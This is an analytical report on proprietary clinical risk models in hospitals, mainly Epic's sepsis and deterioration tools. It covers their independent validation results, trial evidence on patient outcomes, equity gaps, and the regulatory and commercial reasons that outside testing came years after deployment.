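The Rothman Index is a proprietary score from Spacelabs Healthcare. It combines 26 variables from vital signs, laboratory tests and nursing assessments, according to Fitzpatrick, Guck and Van de Louw (2018), in *Impact of Rothman index on delay of ICU transfer*. Scores range from 100, the lowest risk, down to −91. *The Rothman Index predicts unplanned readmissions to intensive care* describes a use beyond warnings at Mission Hospital in North Carolina, where staff also use the score to help decide who can move to a less intensive ward or go home.

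In the Yale comparison, its AUROC was almost identical to NEWS's, and only eCART predicted death better. Its PPV was lower than NEWS's when every score was counted but higher per encounter (15% against 12%), partly because it flagged fewer patients and missed more of those who deteriorated. So a second proprietary product ranked patients reasonably well but did not clearly improve on NEWS, which is free.

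### Relying on the index during COVID-19

Epic's training data for the index ended in 2016, so it contained no COVID-19 patients. When the pandemic filled hospitals in 2020, many still used the index to help decide which patients needed more care. Singh and colleagues write that hospitals used it in conflicting ways and with very different thresholds, and that no peer-reviewed study had yet tested it on any group of patients.

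Their study, the first independent validation of the index, covered 392 COVID-19 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine between March and May 2020. Clinicians could not see the scores. In 103 of the hospitalizations, the patient deteriorated, meaning they needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died. The index had an AUROC of 0.79. At a threshold of 68.8, it flagged 14% of patients, and 74% of those deteriorated, typically a day later. But it missed 61% of the patients who deteriorated.

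Byrd and colleagues tested a threshold of 68.3, almost the same as the one Singh and colleagues used, but got a positive predictive value (PPV) of 10% instead of 74%. Most of this difference comes from how each team defined a correct alert. Singh and colleagues counted an alert as correct if the patient deteriorated at any point in the hospitalization, and 26% of all their patients did. Byrd and colleagues evaluated each score separately and required deterioration within 12 hours, which followed only 0.7% of scores. At a lower threshold that caught half of the scores preceding a deterioration, their PPV was 2.1%, or 48 flagged scores to check for each correct one.

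Hospitals short of beds also wanted to know who could safely leave or move to a field hospital. The index was much less useful for this. Among 286 COVID-19 patients still in the Michigan hospital after two days without deteriorating, its AUROC was 0.65. About 90% of those it labelled low-risk stayed stable, compared with 81% of the whole group, so low-risk patients still had about half the group's overall risk of deteriorating. Singh and colleagues advised against stepping down a patient's care on the score alone.

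The lowest result in the pool, 0.63, also comes from COVID-19 patients at Michigan, in *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* (Mu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022). The study included only patients who needed extra oxygen, which removed many of the easiest patients to rank. This can't fully explain the low score, because a model built at Michigan scored 0.80 on the same 500 patients using eight inputs, including the rate of oxygen flow. Epic's index records whether a patient needs oxygen but not how much, which is a serious gap for a disease that mainly affects the lungs.

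The index worked partly as the hospitals had hoped, ranking COVID-19 patients in general about as well as it ranked other patients. The hospitals had taken a risk in using it, because they had no published evidence that it would do so.

### Differences between groups of patients

Epic did not report how well the index worked by race, ethnicity, age or sex. Singh and colleagues found no sign of bias by race or sex, but their sample was too small to rule it out.

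Byrd and colleagues had a larger sample of 13,918 encounters. They divided the index's sensitivity in each group by its sensitivity in a reference group, so a ratio of 1 means equal sensitivity. Compared with White patients, the ratio was 1.21 for Black patients and 0.64 for American Indian or Alaska Native patients. It was 0.56 for patients under 60 compared with older ones, which means the index was only about half as likely to flag a younger patient who would deteriorate.

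Age is one of the inputs, which may explain that last ratio. A younger patient starts with a lower score and needs worse measurements to reach the threshold. The PPV ratio for younger patients was 1.56, as one would expect if only the sickest of them reached the threshold.

The result for American Indian or Alaska Native patients is based on only 33 deteriorations, so a few patients could change it substantially. The AUROC for this group was no lower than for White patients, which suggests that the index ranked these patients by risk adequately but that too few reached the threshold. Byrd and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that doctors may send White patients to intensive care sooner for the same degree of illness, which would make an accurate model seem to underestimate the risk for everyone else.

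### Epic's other tools

Patel and colleagues also covered tools that predict events that develop more slowly or are less medical. The table also includes the two models already discussed and one that predicts deaths in intensive care.

| Epic tool | What it predicts | Epic's AUROC | Outside AUROC | Range of results | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICU mortality | Death in hospital after intensive care admission | 0.90 | 0.89 | one result | 1 |
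| Deterioration Index | Escalation of care or death within hours | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 7 |
| Readmission | Unplanned return within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 5 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | Death within about a year | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
| Sepsis, first version | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 3 |
| No-show | A missed appointment | 0.77 | about 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |

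Patel and colleagues count the readmission model among those that underperformed, because the confidence interval for their pooled result (0.68 to 0.73) does not overlap with Epic's (0.73 to 0.74). This test is harsh because Epic's interval comes from a single site, so it is narrow and doesn't reflect variation between hospitals. The pooled result also includes a value of 0.51 from an unusual group, 467 patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside hospital. The simple average of the other results is about 0.72. Epic's description of the model was therefore roughly right, though the model was never very accurate.

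The end-of-life gap of 0.13 probably overstates the problem too. About 99% of the patients were in one study of adults aged 65 or older, which found an AUROC of 0.82. The other two studies covered only people with cancer, most of whom were already at high risk, and found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The random-effects average gives these small studies far more weight than their size alone would. The shortfall of 0.07 among older adults is still substantial, though restricting a study by age can make patients harder to rank by risk.

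The no-show model is the hardest to defend. It scored 0.58, not much better than chance, across more than 92,000 primary care patients and 0.65 at an HIV clinic.

### What separates the models that held up?

One plausible answer is how objective the outcome is, since deaths and moves to intensive care are easier to identify in the record than sepsis. Byrd and colleagues' results fit this idea. The Deterioration Index predicted death within 24 hours with an AUROC of 0.877, but its AUROC for intensive care transfer, which depends on a doctor's decision and a free bed, was only 0.719.

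The other tools contradict that explanation. The end-of-life index also predicts death, and the missed-appointment model predicts an outcome that leaves little room for dispute, yet both performed well below Epic's figures.

Another possible explanation is that models hold up better when they use a patient's current physical state to predict events a few hours or days ahead. Falling blood pressure means much the same in Connecticut as in Michigan, while missed appointments depend on buses, work schedules and how a clinic sends reminders, which vary from place to place. But the first sepsis model was also supposed to look only hours ahead, so this explanation has to make an exception for models with label leakage.

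With only six models, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose the first three in the table held up and the last three did not. Any unrelated yes-or-no feature shared by three of the six would have a 1 in 10 chance of dividing them the same way, so someone who tried ten such features could expect one to fit by luck. All six models also come from one company, two of the comparisons rest on one or two studies, and reclassifying the readmission model would change the pattern. A hospital therefore can't safely infer from the type of outcome a new model predicts that it will perform as advertised.

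## Do these models help patients?

These models sometimes help patients, but that depends at least as much on how staff respond to an alert as on how well the model ranks patients. In a small randomized study of the first Epic Sepsis Model, patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner when staff could see their alerts. Nobody seems to have shown in a randomized trial that an Epic model reduces deaths. Two large randomized trials of other alert systems found fewer deaths, and one of the systems used a very simple score.

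### Why accuracy and benefit can come apart

An alert speeds up treatment only if the patient has the condition, staff aren't already treating it, and somebody responds. In rough terms:

patients treated sooner = alerts × PPV × share not yet treated × share staff act on

Suppose hospital A buys an accurate model and shows its alerts in a pop-up that busy nurses mostly dismiss. Hospital B has a worse model but sends a dedicated team to every flagged patient. All the numbers here are invented:

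| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients who have sepsis | 300 (PPV 30%) | 150 (PPV 15%) |
| Of those, not yet treated | 60 | 60 |
| Of those, treated sooner because of the alert | 20 | 54 |

Hospital B helps more patients with a model that is half as precise, but it also has to send its team to 850 people who don't have sepsis.

The share of patients not yet treated is often small. At Michigan Medicine, clinicians had usually ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues tracked four orders there and found that clinicians placed none of them in only 6% of sepsis hospitalizations. Because staff rarely missed a patient altogether, an alert would mostly have to help by prompting them to act sooner.

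### The first Epic Sepsis Model in emergency departments

The best evidence for the first Epic model comes from MetroHealth, a safety-net hospital in Cleveland. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues randomized 598 emergency patients there who reached the alert threshold between August and December 2019 (*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, 2022).

*Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021), a talk to Ohio hospitals, describes the hospital's careful preparation. The hospital first ran the model silently for nine months. At a threshold of 5, the model would have produced fewer than 12 alerts a day, and 54% of them would have come before the patient got antibiotics. The hospital then standardized its response to sepsis for all patients and trained its staff.

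Patients were split into two groups by the last digit of their internal ID number. For one group, the software displayed each alert as a flag on the department's patient board and notified an emergency pharmacist. For the other, it recorded the alerts without showing them to anyone.

| | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
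| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Died within 28 days | 9.9% | 6.0% | 0.077 |
| Came back to the hospital within 28 days | 30.7% | 24.6% | 0.096 |

This design can support a causal claim about antibiotic timing because a patient's ID number is unrelated to how ill they are. The gain was also larger, as it should have been, among the 341 patients whose score reached the threshold before they got antibiotics. Their median time to antibiotics fell from 3.6 hours to 2.7.

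It's less clear that the model caused the improvement. The median time from alert to antibiotic order fell from 1.4 hours to 0.6, but the time from order to first dose also fell, from 0.7 hours to 0.4. Doctors had already decided to treat when they placed the order, so the pharmacist probably shortened the second interval.

The difference in deaths, 31 against 17, could be due to chance, because the data are compatible with mortality anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower to slightly higher with visible alerts. Faster antibiotics are unlikely to explain a difference that large. If each hour of delay raises the odds of death by 4%, as in the New York data, treating patients 0.7 hours sooner would lower mortality only from 9.9% to about 9.7%. In Tarabichi's data, antibiotic timing accounted for only about 3% of the variation in days alive and out of hospital. Either the difference was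 due to chance, or the alert improved care in some other way.

The same staff treated both groups and could see which patients had a flag. Epic's director of nursing said in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the study stopped early because the new routine was working so well. Stopping when results look good tends to exaggerate an effect, because a study is more likely to stop when chance has inflated its results.

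Doctors at Louisiana State University in Baton Rouge came to the opposite conclusion about the same model. Healio's *Use of EHR integrated sepsis model did not impact time to antibiotics* (2022) describes their review of 226 emergency patients from early 2019 and quotes Daniel Burgin, who presented the work: "We did not find the model to improve antibiotic orders." When a patient's score reached 6, clinicians saw a set of suggested orders. About three quarters of the patients who received antibiotics had a score below 6. Among the 21 patients whom a panel judged to have sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition, the typical antibiotic order came five minutes before the score reached 6.

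Burgin's team found that patients with a score of 6 or more got antibiotics 50 minutes sooner than the rest. But high scorers are sicker, and doctors treat sicker patients faster anyway, so the difference isn't evidence that the alerts helped. The review can't show that they failed either, because it had no group of similar patients without alerts. It does show that the alerts often came too late to matter. The two hospitals' results are compatible, because about half of MetroHealth's alerts were also late, and MetroHealth assigned a pharmacist to the rest.

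*Do Customized Electronic Health Records Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians*, a conference abstract, describes a hospital's own alert that may have been timelier and more accurate than Epic's. The abstract concludes that this alert didn't speed up antibiotic orders, on the grounds that patients received antibiotics 0.9 hours later when the alert came first than when it came afterward. This comparison is close to circular, because the alert has more time to come first when a patient waits longer for antibiotics.

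### How a before-and-after study can mislead

Most studies of sepsis alerts compare patients before and after a hospital turns them on. *Clinical Impact of a Sepsis Alert System Plus Electronic Sepsis Navigator* (2023) shows how misleading that comparison can be. One hospital introduced alerts from the first Epic model along with a navigator, a screen that guides staff through sepsis care. Three sister hospitals kept a simpler alert based on the SIRS criteria. The study covered 5,368 admissions.

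| | Median time from arrival to antimicrobials |
|---|---|
| Epic alert hospital, before | 6.20 hours |
| Epic alert hospital, after | 3.33 hours |
| Sister hospitals, same period as "after" | 3.22 hours |

The first two rows show a saving of almost three hours, but the Epic alert may not have caused it. The last row suggests that something else saved the time, or that a basic SIRS alert works just as well. The study can't separate those explanations because no hospital went without alerts.

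Sepsis death rates have the same problem, and they can also fall simply because staff diagnose more mild cases. For example, a hospital might diagnose sepsis in 1,000 patients a year, of whom 150 die. New alerts prompt staff to test more people, and they find 200 mild cases they would previously have missed. Four of these patients die, as they would have without the alerts. Sepsis mortality falls from 15% to 12.8%, even though no patient has lived longer.

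COMPOSER, a deep-learning sepsis model from the University of California San Diego, sends its alerts to nurses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis at two emergency departments from January 2021 to April 2023. *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* reports that after the hospitals switched on the alerts, sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points and the share of patients who received all the recommended early treatments rose by 5 points.

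Those gains are plausible, but the study's design can only suggest that COMPOSER saved lives, not establish it. Better treatment alongside fewer deaths is more convincing than fewer deaths alone. However, the earlier period included the Delta and Omicron waves of COVID-19, and a drop of 1.9 points is about what the invented hospital got by counting more mild cases.

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 meta-analysis, pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with sepsis alerts (95% confidence interval 9% to 29%). The interval doesn't account for bias in the studies. If most of them share the weaknesses of before-and-after comparisons, pooling makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

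### Doctors who confirm alerts, and doctors who don't

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts a clinician to open each alert and record whether the patient seems to have sepsis. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that the system monitored 590,736 patients and that the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for how ill patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

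TREWS had flagged everyone in both groups, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones. It provides very little evidence about hospitals without TREWS, so the result doesn't measure how many lives the software saved. Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm. They would find it easier to confirm a textbook case with a high fever than a confused patient with vague symptoms, and the second patient might have been more likely to die regardless of care. A doctor with time to answer an alert probably also has more time for the patient. Adams and colleagues could adjust only for differences that appear in the medical record.

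The result is still some evidence for the alerts, because the case for them would have been much weaker if quick confirmation had made no difference to survival.

### What randomized trials of other alerts found

Few trials have tested whether these models help patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts. Only three measured effects on care or outcomes, and one of those was randomized.

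That trial included 574 patients with sepsis at a Thai hospital. The alert raised the share who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, and within three hours from 89.0% to 94.5%. The model ranked patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but the median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff there already gave antibiotics much faster than MetroHealth's staff did, so even an excellent model could save little time.

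A much cruder alert had a larger effect in a much larger trial. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi et al., 2024) tested an alert based only on qSOFA, the three-item bedside score, in about 60,000 patients on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia. The wards switched the alert on in random order. The adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Because every ward moved from no alert to alert, this estimate depends on adjusting properly for other changes over time. Even so, the evidence for this alert is stronger than the evidence for any proprietary sepsis model, although the Surviving Sepsis Campaign advises against using qSOFA for screening.

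Deterioration alerts have a positive trial too. The CONCERN model looks for signs of worry in nurses' records, such as extra measurements in the middle of the night. In a trial of about 60,000 admissions, investigators randomized 74 hospital units to use it or not. In-hospital mortality was 0.55% with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one fewer death per 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch. A 42% reduction is surprisingly large for a warning system, and a replication by another team would be useful.

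CONCERN deliberately uses staff behavior, the kind of information that made the first Epic model look better than it was, but it alerts doctors to a nurse's concern that they may not know about. So a model like this can be useful, provided its alerts go to people other than those whose behavior triggered them.

Two US trials, together called SEPTIC, should provide more evidence on sepsis. They test pop-up alerts based on SIRS, one in emergency patients and the other in inpatients. According to the registration, Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Emergency Department Patients*, the trials are needed because hospitals use these alerts widely without knowing whether they improve care.

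### The Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of the index on four general medical units at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the doctor, who were supposed to meet, go through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The alert was mediocre by ordinary standards. In Stanford's earlier test, it caught about 20% of deteriorations at that threshold, and about 20% of its alerts were right.

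The team used a regression discontinuity design. A patient who peaks at 64.8 is almost identical to one who peaks at 65.2, but only the second patient triggers an alert. If outcomes jump at exactly 65, the alert is the likely cause. In practice, the researchers fitted a straight line to the outcomes on each side of the threshold and measured the gap where the lines meet it:

Y = a + τD + b(S − 65) + cD(S − 65)

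Y is 1 if the patient had an emergency team call, a move to intensive care or a cardiac arrest, and 0 otherwise. S is the patient's highest score, D is 1 if S is at least 65, and τ is the effect of the alert. The analysis included only patients within 7 points of the threshold and gave more weight to those closer to it. A patient at 68.5 had half the weight of a patient at 65.

Of 9,938 patients, 963 had scores close enough to the alert threshold to be included in the comparison. The estimated effect was a drop of 10.4 percentage points in escalations of care (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The same calculation showed no significant jump among patients from before the intervention or on units without it, which makes it less likely that something odd about the score itself produced the result.

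This is a fairly credible causal estimate, but only for patients whose scores peaked near 65. It doesn't directly measure the effect on those who reached 85. It's also fragile, because the interval included zero when Gallo and colleagues widened the window beyond 9 points. The estimate for deaths was a drop of 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from 6.4 points fewer to 5.6 points more, so the study couldn't detect even a large effect on mortality.

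The number of emergency team calls is also an imperfect measure of how many patients got worse. A doctor who is already at the bedside for a checklist has less reason to call the team, so some of the drop in calls may reflect a change in who came to help.

Gallo and colleagues also cite a review that found only one earlier deterioration-score trial that randomized individual patients. That trial found no significant effect on transfers to intensive care.

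### Alerts sent straight to the response team

In July, RWJBarnabas Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital group, announced results from 11 hospitals and 23,132 patients whose Deterioration Index put them at high risk. The death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the group introduced the alerts. Emergency team calls, which the group counted as part of the solution, rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

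The group had decided to send its most urgent alerts to the response team instead of the patient's own nurse or doctor, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. A score above 60 notifies the team on their phones. The software withholds the notification if the patient is already getting intensive or comfort care, or had an emergency call or sepsis alert in the past six hours, as Pennic (2026) explains in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*.

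The widely repeated figure of 18% is a reduction in the adjusted odds of death, which doesn't mean 18% fewer deaths. The unadjusted odds fell 24%, so adjustment removed about a quarter of the improvement, presumably because the later patients were at somewhat lower risk. An 18% drop in the odds would lower mortality from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or by 3.3 percentage points.

That is still a lot of lives, perhaps too many for the alerts alone to have saved. Emergency calls rose by about 12 per 100 stays. If the extra calls explained the whole reduction, roughly one in four of them would have saved a life. Calls that would have happened anyway may also have come sooner, which would make that figure less implausible. But Andy Anderson, a co-author, says in Southwick (2026), *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the project also led the group to reorganize its response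 teams so that a full team was available around the clock. Better-staffed teams could reduce deaths without any model. The group was also still moving its hospitals onto Epic's record system when it began work on the alerts.

This is before-and-after evidence, so it can't show that the index caused the improvement. RWJBarnabas doesn't really claim it did. Stephen O'Mahony, the senior author, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm".

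### False alarms, ignored alerts and unneeded antibiotics

Alert fatigue is the tendency of staff to stop responding to alerts that are usually wrong. Researchers worry about it, but few studies measure the harm it does. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 60% would be a reasonable balance between fatigue and better decisions. Epic's sepsis models have had PPVs far below that in independent tests.

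The workload is easier to estimate. At a threshold of 14, version 2 would flag about 50 patients a day at the University of Michigan. If each check took ten minutes, which is a guess, staff would spend more than eight hours a day on them. The larger effect may be on the patients those staff would otherwise have been looking after, but that is very hard to measure.

Staff ignore alerts from some systems more often than others. Clinicians at the TREWS hospitals evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. At RWJBarnabas, most high-risk stays had no emergency team call even after notifications became automatic, although some of those patients were receiving comfort care and others may have had an informal visit.

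Pressure to treat quickly has caused overtreatment before. Tarabichi cites pneumonia, where a proposal to judge hospitals on how fast they gave antibiotics led to wrong diagnoses and unnecessary prescriptions, documented by 2007. MetroHealth looked for the same problem and didn't find it. About 68% of one group and 70% of the other received antibiotics, and diagnoses of *C. difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, did not differ. But with 598 patients, the study could easily have missed a rise of five percentage points in antibiotic use. Because *C. difficile* is uncommon, it could also have missed a much larger relative rise in those infections.

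### What counts as failure?

The Michigan studies support the criticism that the first Epic Sepsis Model ranked patients poorly and that its alerts came too late. Whether the model changed care depended on the hospital. MetroHealth treated patients faster with the same model, even though about half its alerts came after antibiotics, because the hospital used it in one department, kept alerts rare and had a pharmacist respond to them.

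A model affects patients only by changing their care, but how well it ranks them by risk and how early it alerts staff still matter. Even a good response routine can't make up for late alerts, and every false alarm uses up some of the staff time the routine depends on. Ranking and timing are also much easier to measure than deaths, so a hospital can use them to rule a model out, though not to show that it helps. Version 2 ranks patients much better than the original, but whether it gets them treated sooner or helps more of them survive is still unknown.

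A hospital deciding whether to pay for a proprietary score would learn most from a trial in which two groups of wards had the same response team and checklist, but one group used the proprietary score to trigger them and the other used a free score such as NEWS. The closest comparison so far was between Epic's sepsis alert and the SIRS alerts at sister hospitals, and the free SIRS criteria did just as well.

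## Why did independent checks come years after deployment, and what do the rules now require?

Independent checks came late mainly because nobody had to do them. Epic could release a sepsis model without showing its results to a regulator. Hospitals could switch the model on without testing it, and those that tested it could keep the results private. As of December 2026, US law still doesn't require anyone outside the vendor to test a sepsis model before hundreds of hospitals use it. A federal rule that requires vendors to disclose how they validated such models ends on December 28.

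### The same delay, twice

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 2018, though one health system had a license in 2017 | August 2022 (November by another account) |
| First independent test | June 2021, at Michigan | 2025, at one safety-net hospital |
| First independent test at several hospitals | 2023, nine hospitals in one network | February 2026, four health systems |
| Reported users around that time | 170 customers in 2021 | 95 organizations with 731 hospitals in 2025 |

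Epic disputes part of the first column. It complained to the Pew Charitable Trusts, a US research and policy organization, that the Michigan researchers had ignored two earlier studies of the model, according to Pew's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. But an Epic employee coauthored one of them, the Colorado preprint, and the South Carolina team didn't publish the other in full until 2023.

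The second delay is harder to excuse. By 2022 everyone involved knew how badly the first model had done at Michigan, yet it took another three and a half years for anyone to publish a test of its replacement across several health systems. The dates that Wong and colleagues give for that test show where the time went:

| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| From Epic's release to the first of the four health systems going live | August 2022 to August 2023 | 12 months |
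| Collecting scores at the four systems | August 2023 to March 2025 | 18 months |
| From the last data to the start of the analysis | March to July 2025 | 4 months |
| Analysis | July 23 to August 19, 2025 | 4 weeks |
| From the end of the analysis to publication | August 2025 to February 2026 | 6 months |

The analysis was the quick part of the work. Emory collected its 54,420 encounters, including 1,880 with sepsis, in two months, so the study did not need 18 months of data from every site. A hospital group of that size could have run a respectable test within six months of switching the model on if someone there had been responsible for doing it.

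The Deterioration Index followed much the same course. Epic released it in 2017, and the first independent validation came out in 2021.

### Did secrecy stop people from checking?

The Michigan researchers blamed "confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents", as Fierce Healthcare reported in 2021. Epic kept its accuracy figures on a website for customers, but it told Pew that more than 2,300 hospitals and 48,000 clinics could see its models and the supporting documents.

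A hospital can test a model without those documents. It needs the scores the software has produced and the records of the patients who got them. Every hospital running the model had both, as the Michigan team did, so secrecy can't explain why so few of the other 169 customers published a test.

Epic's figures were hard to challenge because a hospital that read them on the customer website had no public result to compare them with, and researchers at hospitals without Epic's software couldn't examine them at all. Michael Pencina, who directs Duke University's health AI program, said that Epic and other developers had "used the environment to their advantage", according to Duke AI Health.

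Access to information from Epic was still fairly informal by the time of version 2. Wong and colleagues cite a February 2025 Microsoft Teams meeting with two Epic employees as the source of the company's own accuracy figures.

### A free model, and payments for using one

When a hospital buys a product, someone usually has to justify the price, and that is a natural time to ask for evidence. Epic includes its sepsis model at no charge with record software the hospital already owns. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the Michigan researchers gave two reasons why hundreds of hospitals had started using such algorithms: "ease of integration within the EHR" and loose federal regulation.

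The health news site STAT reported in July 2021 that Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its prediction algorithms, through an "honor roll" program that began in 2017. Hospitals that started using the algorithms and made other technical upgrades could receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's summary of the investigation, *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

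Epic answered that the program was voluntary. Members did have to use some model to predict sepsis early, because sepsis is the leading cause of death in hospitals, but they could use another vendor's model or build their own.

That is a real but incomplete defense against the charge that Epic bought adoption of its own product. A hospital that needed a sepsis model to qualify could switch on the free one in its record software, or buy or build another and connect it. Most would presumably choose the free one. Glenn Cohen, who directs Harvard's center on health law and bioethics, made a narrower criticism that holds up better. He said that if Epic pays hospitals to adopt its algorithms, its adoption figures are weak evidence of how good the algorithms are. He also noted that Epic had not published its criteria for the awards.

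STAT's findings, as Becker's summarized them, don't show that any particular hospital skipped a test because of the money. Some hospitals told STAT that their patients had benefited after staff spent at least a year refining the model. A program that pays hospitals for switching on a model gives them a reason to start refining it, but perhaps not to finish.

### Pressure to do something about sepsis

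US hospitals had been reporting on the SEP-1 quality measure for about two years when the first Epic model reached them. At that time, hospitals lost money if they failed to report the measure, but a low score brought only bad publicity. Medicare began counting the score itself toward hospitals' payments in fiscal year 2026. The American Council on Science and Health's *Unregulated Algorithms in Healthcare* overstates the earlier pressure when it describes Medicare as penalizing hospitals that start antibiotics too slowly.

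Wong and colleagues attribute the wide adoption of automated sepsis tools to the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's clinical guidelines, which strongly recommend that hospitals screen their patients.

The SEP-1 quality measure helps explain why hospitals wanted a sepsis alert quickly. It explains the missing tests less well, because the Deterioration Index had no comparable measure and still went four years without an independent validation. At most, SEP-1 may have made hospitals more willing to tolerate a poor alert. It records whether staff completed a set of steps on time, and an alert that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can still remind a nurse to draw blood for the second lactate test. A hospital could then mistake an improved SEP-1 score for evidence that the model was predicting sepsis.

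### Who could test a model?

The best figures on local testing come from Nong and colleagues (2025) at the University of Minnesota, who analyzed answers from 2,425 hospitals to the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey. About 65% used AI or other predictive models within their record software, and most of those models came from the software's vendor. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, according to *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests* in Becker's Hospital Review. About a quarter of all hospitals therefore used models whose accuracy they had not themselves checked.

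Hospitals checked their predictive models more often if they had built their own tools, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that didn't build their own may have checked less because people don't question a free feature. But hospitals that can build a model also have staff who can test one, and the survey can't show which explains the difference.

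Nong's team suggested that a hospital might not do a thorough evaluation because of cost, a lack of technical skills or financial incentive, an underestimate of the harm, or a belief that nobody required it (Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*). These reasons are the researchers' interpretations and did not come from the hospitals.

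Lack of staff is a good explanation for the delay at small rural hospitals, but not for the overall delay, because large academic centers with their own data scientists were among the early users. It also doesn't explain the gap between reported checks and published studies. More than 1,000 hospitals said they had checked accuracy (61% of the 1,696 that MedTech Dive reports were using models). Yet Patel and colleagues searched everything published up to August 2025 and found only three studies of the first sepsis model that met their criteria.

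Some of those thousand hospitals surely did only a modest check, such as looking at a vendor's dashboard, and many will have checked a different model. Even so, hospitals must hold far more test results than journals have published. They have little reason to publish, because the work takes months, the result may embarrass a supplier they depend on, and a mediocre AUROC from one more hospital is hard to get into a good journal. So each new customer starts from the vendor's figures, even if a dozen other hospitals have already found them too high.

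In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported using predictive AI, up from 66% in 2023. These figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, published by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that certifies health record software.

### Nobody collected reports of harm

Pew pointed out in its article on the Michigan study that the United States had no formal system for tracking the model's safety across hospitals. If a patient got the wrong care because of faulty AI, nobody had to report it to a central body.

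This mattered, but a reporting system probably wouldn't have exposed the first model's weaknesses either. If a patient dies of sepsis that neither the model nor her doctors detected, nobody on the ward has a reason to report the missing alert, because hospitals saw such deaths long before they had any software. The Michigan researchers found the missed cases only because they reviewed ten months of records and applied the same definition of sepsis to every patient.

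Pew also mentions proposals to monitor these products after release, much as regulators monitor drugs. Routinely counting alerts and sepsis cases across many hospitals would have caught the problem, unlike waiting for complaints.

No single cause accounts for the delay. Secrecy and sepsis targets seem to have mattered less than the critics suggested, and the model's being free and built in somewhat more. The best-supported explanation is that whoever checked a model and published the results bore the expense, while others got the benefit. This also fits version 2, for which the delay was just as long even though the old model's failure was well known by then.

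### How decision support escaped device law

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, the exclusion has four criteria. Software has to meet all of them:

1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring device.
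2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or offers recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

A program that reminds a doctor of a drug interaction and shows the relevant guideline passes easily. A sepsis model that reads typed-in vital signs and laboratory results arguably passes the first two tests, but the last is much harder. In the invented example from earlier, the patient's score reaches 41 in the middle of the night. His nurse can look up his temperature and white cell count, but she can't work out why a large set of decision trees produced a score of 41 from them, and she has other patients waiting.

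The Act left the FDA to explain how it would apply these criteria, and the agency didn't publish final guidance until September 2022. Epic released its first sepsis model between the Act and that guidance. In 2021 MedCity News wrote that hospitals were using algorithms "often with little regulatory review or outside scrutiny".

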